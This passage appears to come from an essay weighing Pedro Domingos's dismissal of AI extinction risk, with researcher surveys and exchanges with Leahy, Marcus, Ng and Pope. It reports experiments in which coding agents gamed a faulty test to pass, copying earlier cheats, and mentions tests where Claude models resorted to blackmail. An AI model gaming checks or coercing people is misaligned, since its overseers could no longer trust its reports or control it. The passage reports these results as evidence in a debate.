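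Domingos suggested to ITIF that governments use AIs to deal with other AIs. In one of the experiments, a small-scale version of this idea, an AI reviewer accepted or rejected each submission. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which supports Domingos's view that bad work can be easy to recognise. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Such a reviewer can keep bad code out of use, but it doesn't by itself stop later agents from cheating. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't write their code to fit.

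The results varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but about 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

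## The dispute over ridicule in his posts

Domingos made his arguments about goals and checking in essays and interviews, where he had room to explain them. His posts on X make their points in a line or two, and critics complain that he uses them to mock people who fear AI. In one undated example, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Domingos says that the scenarios of "AI doomers" look less and less plausible as people get to know AI better.

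It is hard to say how much of what he posts is ridicule. Domingos does not seem to have answered any named critic's published objection to a specific post, and Roman Leventov's charge of strawmanning was about a podcast. That leaves the claims he makes in this style and the question of whether ridicule is a reasonable response to people who fear AI.

The line about familiarity, at least, can be tested against evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that caused an uproar. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" among millions of people who had just discovered that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. ChatGPT had been available for almost four years by then, so many of these people must have been used to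 AI. Their panic is the opposite of what Domingos's line would lead one to expect, though it is weaker evidence than an opinion poll.

He could answer that these people were frightened by the researchers' numbers, not by anything they had seen AI do. That may be right, but it exposes a weakness in his point. The scenarios he mocks concern systems much more capable than the ones people use every day, so someone who finds a current chatbot helpful and a little dim has learned very little about its successors.

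### The word "doomer"

"Doomer" is a label opponents use for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe, and some of those people find it offensive. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about public panics over technology, tried to define the term in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023). By her definition, a doomer makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, offers no evidence for them, and has watched or read too much science fiction. He also says that AI must be stopped, that only he and a chosen few can stop it, and that frightened people should therefore give him money. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added a seventh criterion, that doomers ignore the costs of what they propose.

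Weiss-Blatt was responding to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. Marcus doubted that robots would take over but feared that AI-written misinformation would undermine democracy, and he asked whether that made him a doomer. She said it did not, because a doomer has to meet all seven criteria. She thought Tristan Harris, a campaigner against the harms of social media, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, met all of them.

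This definition is openly mocking and circular. If a doomer is by definition someone without evidence, nobody needs to examine the evidence a doomer offers. It is also narrower than common usage. Stuart Russell gives a step-by-step argument for the danger and proposes a design for safer machines, so he would not fit Weiss-Blatt's definition, yet a reader commenting under her article put him on a list of doomers.

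Domingos doesn't appear to have said whom he is ridiculing. A reader of his posts can't tell whether he is laughing only at people who are certain of extinction or also at a colleague who puts the chance at one in twenty. The difference matters a great deal when assessing the most easily checked statement attributed to him on the subject.

### Do most AI researchers think it is baloney?

In 2023 Domingos reportedly posted that most AI researchers think the idea of AI ending civilisation is baloney. He might have meant that most of them think it unlikely, or that they think it is nonsense and not worth anyone's time, which is what "baloney" usually means.

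The best-known evidence is a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues published the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, while a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 14.4%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

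Domingos is right on the weaker reading. At least half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or lower, and Gizmodo reports that roughly 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. But the answers don't fit the stronger reading, because people don't usually give a 5% chance to something they consider nonsense. Breezy Scroll, a news site, reports that almost 58% saw a risk of about 5%, and quotes Grace as saying that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible" that advanced AI destroys humanity.

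On 45 Graus, Domingos put the chance of a machine turning evil at 0.001%. The median estimate among his colleagues in the survey is 5,000 times higher. The two figures measure slightly different things, since he was talking about a properly designed machine going wrong by itself, but no plausible difference in wording explains a gap that large.

A defender of Domingos could point out that only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team invited took part in the survey. If 58% of those who took part put the risk at 5% or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the people who didn't reply would have given lower numbers, to 94%, if none of them would. Neither extreme is likely, but people who already worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its future, in which case the published figures are too high.

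Christopher Manning, a Stanford specialist in language processing, has made a claim close to Domingos's about those silent colleagues. He says the field has a large, quiet majority who are busy building useful software and don't share the views of the loud people who talk about existential risk. He may well be right, but he adds that this majority believes the risks can be mitigated, which implies that they don't think the risks are baloney.

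Another objection is that the respondents didn't know what they were estimating. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the imagined systems could do or when they would exist. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be at least one survey about it. That is a good reason to run a survey, but it doesn't address the complaint that the questions were vague. A respondent with no idea of the answer may write 5% just because it seems suitably small.

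So the survey is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. A reader commenting on Weiss-Blatt's article argued more generally that an average of people's guesses about disaster is no evidence that disaster is likely. But Domingos's post was about what researchers think, and a survey, even a flawed one, is the right kind of evidence for that. He doesn't seem to have offered any evidence of his own.

Another survey offers Domingos more support. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of written answers in which researchers described their concerns about AI, and existential risk was not among the ten most common. The person who sorted most of the answers found the researchers' worries far more immediate and more varied than talk of extinction suggests. But the survey measures what researchers worry about most, not what they think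 could happen. A researcher can worry mainly about misinformation and still think there is a 5% chance of something much worse.

Together, the figures support a plainer version of the post, that most AI researchers think extinction is unlikely and spend little time worrying about it, but they don't support the word that made the post funny.

### His answer to Connor Leahy

Domingos jokes about these fears, but he also discusses them seriously. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who helped found the open-source group EleutherAI, told Imran Garda of TRT World, an English-language Turkish news channel, that AI might doom humanity within a year. The interview became one of the most watched in the series, and the channel invited Domingos to give a second opinion at length.

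According to TRT World's *Pedro Domingos is the AI expert urging us to calm down*, Domingos replied that AI is no existential threat and called it a tool that can enhance human abilities and help solve global problems. He told Garda that people should embrace the future because the power of AI is in their own hands.

Domingos comes out of this exchange better than his reputation would suggest because he gave a named opponent reasons, though familiar ones. Leahy could agree that AI will help solve global problems and still expect it to escape human control. When Domingos says that AI's power is in people's hands, he assumes what Leahy disputes.

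Leahy was also an easy opponent. In late 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe at over 90%, and most of the researchers in Grace's survey would have found both that figure and his one-year warning far too pessimistic. Viewers of the two interviews heard from one man who thinks disaster is nearly certain and another who thinks it is nearly impossible, while the typical researcher in the survey thinks it is improbable but quite possible.

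### The case for mockery

Nobody seems to have published a defence of Domingos's use of ridicule specifically, but one could argue that a patient rebuttal can make an absurd claim look more respectable than it is, and that a joke may be a more accurate reply. Domingos has some standing to make this argument because he also mocks the technology industry, most fully in his novel *2040*.

A reader who commented on the Techdirt article put the argument well. He wrote that he would be happy to engage with an argument backed by reliable evidence, but he thought that most predictions of doom were bare scenarios, which left him nothing to refute. Weiss-Blatt's additional reason for being rude was that people who want drastic measures on weak evidence can hardly expect gentle treatment. Yudkowsky, for example, had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre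 by airstrike.

Ridicule also has some historical support. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that new technologies set off predictable moral panics, and a website called Pessimists Archive collects examples. People once feared that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies, and anyone who laughed at these fears at the time was right.

But a collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, because the archive leaves out the warnings that proved correct. The demand for evidence is fairer but hard to meet. Another reader pointed out that the systems people fear don't exist yet, so for now the case has to rest on comparison and logic. Some more direct evidence has appeared since that exchange in 2023, including the tests in which Claude models resorted to blackmail and GLM-5.3 reasoned about its own training. People can dispute what these results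 mean, but the results make the subject harder to dismiss.

Mockery also works better when the joke contains an objection that an opponent can answer, as Domingos's joke about stupid computers does. Saying that doomers' scenarios look far-fetched only reports an impression. If he finds a particular step in Russell's off-switch argument ridiculous, he could make fun of that step, and readers would learn where he thinks the mistake is.

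### Insiders and outsiders

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) describes how Robin Hanson, an economist who has long argued with Yudkowsky about AI, explains the lack of detail without assuming rudeness. Small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders usually don't bother to learn. The outsiders then attack the general plausibility of the belief while the insiders wait for someone to address their specific arguments, so each side thinks the other has no answer.

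This fits much of what Domingos says about AI risk, and it partly excuses him. Nobody has time to learn the vocabulary of every group that predicts the end of the world, and it is often sensible to judge an unlikely claim by its general plausibility. But the excuse has weakened over time, because by 2023 the people expressing concern included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most distinguished researchers in Domingos's field. The language is also not very foreign to him, since objective functions are central to both sides' arguments.

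Pope, who calls himself an alignment insider and puts the chance of doom at about 5%, gave specific objections to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, going through it claim by claim. Yudkowsky had used ice cream to illustrate how training can go wrong. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, salt and fat because these helped their ancestors survive, and people then invented a food that satisfies the taste far better than anything evolution had prepared them for. Pope replied that there is no mystery in this, because eating ice cream triggers the brain's reward circuits, which makes a person want more. He thought the lesson for AI was to avoid rewarding a system for bad actions.

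His answer is open to challenge, because a system may come across a tempting bad action that never arose in training, just as people came across ice cream. But the disagreement is now about whether developers can foresee and discourage such actions well enough, which researchers can test with experiments.

This much effort doesn't guarantee a good discussion. Yudkowsky first responded that the essay was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He also objected that Pope had picked an unscripted interview for a general audience rather than his more careful written arguments. Domingos might reasonably conclude that a joke would have taken less effort and achieved about as much. But other readers discussed Pope's points in detail, and perhaps they were the people worth writing for.

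### How other sceptics have done it

A sceptic can be blunt about the idea of extinction without ridiculing the people who believe in it. During the uproar over Coxon's resignation, Anderson Cooper interviewed him on television, and Coxon said that humans might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told Cooper he needn't worry about that, and blamed "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" for drawing attention away from the harm AI already does.

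In the same article, Marcus defended Coxon against people who were spreading falsehoods about his career and calling him a political operative. He thought that some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative, and that Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe but less qualified on some other matters. This assessment helps readers use Coxon's testimony even if they reject his forecast, which Domingos's line about doomers does not do.

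Andrew Ng is the closest comparison to Domingos, as a machine-learning researcher of similar standing who is just as doubtful. At the end of May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ng (2023) responded the following week in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He wasn't especially gentle, comparing the fears to earlier moral panics and recommending an article that called AI doomerism a decoy.

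But Ng also wrote that he respected some of the people who had signed, and that this gave him an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and make sure he understood the risk. He was arranging to talk to people who might be able to explain how AI could cause extinction, and promised to report what he learned. He also asked his followers, on the same social network Domingos used, to suggest others he should talk to. Asking didn't require him to give up his own view, and in 2026 he was still saying that human-level AI is decades away.
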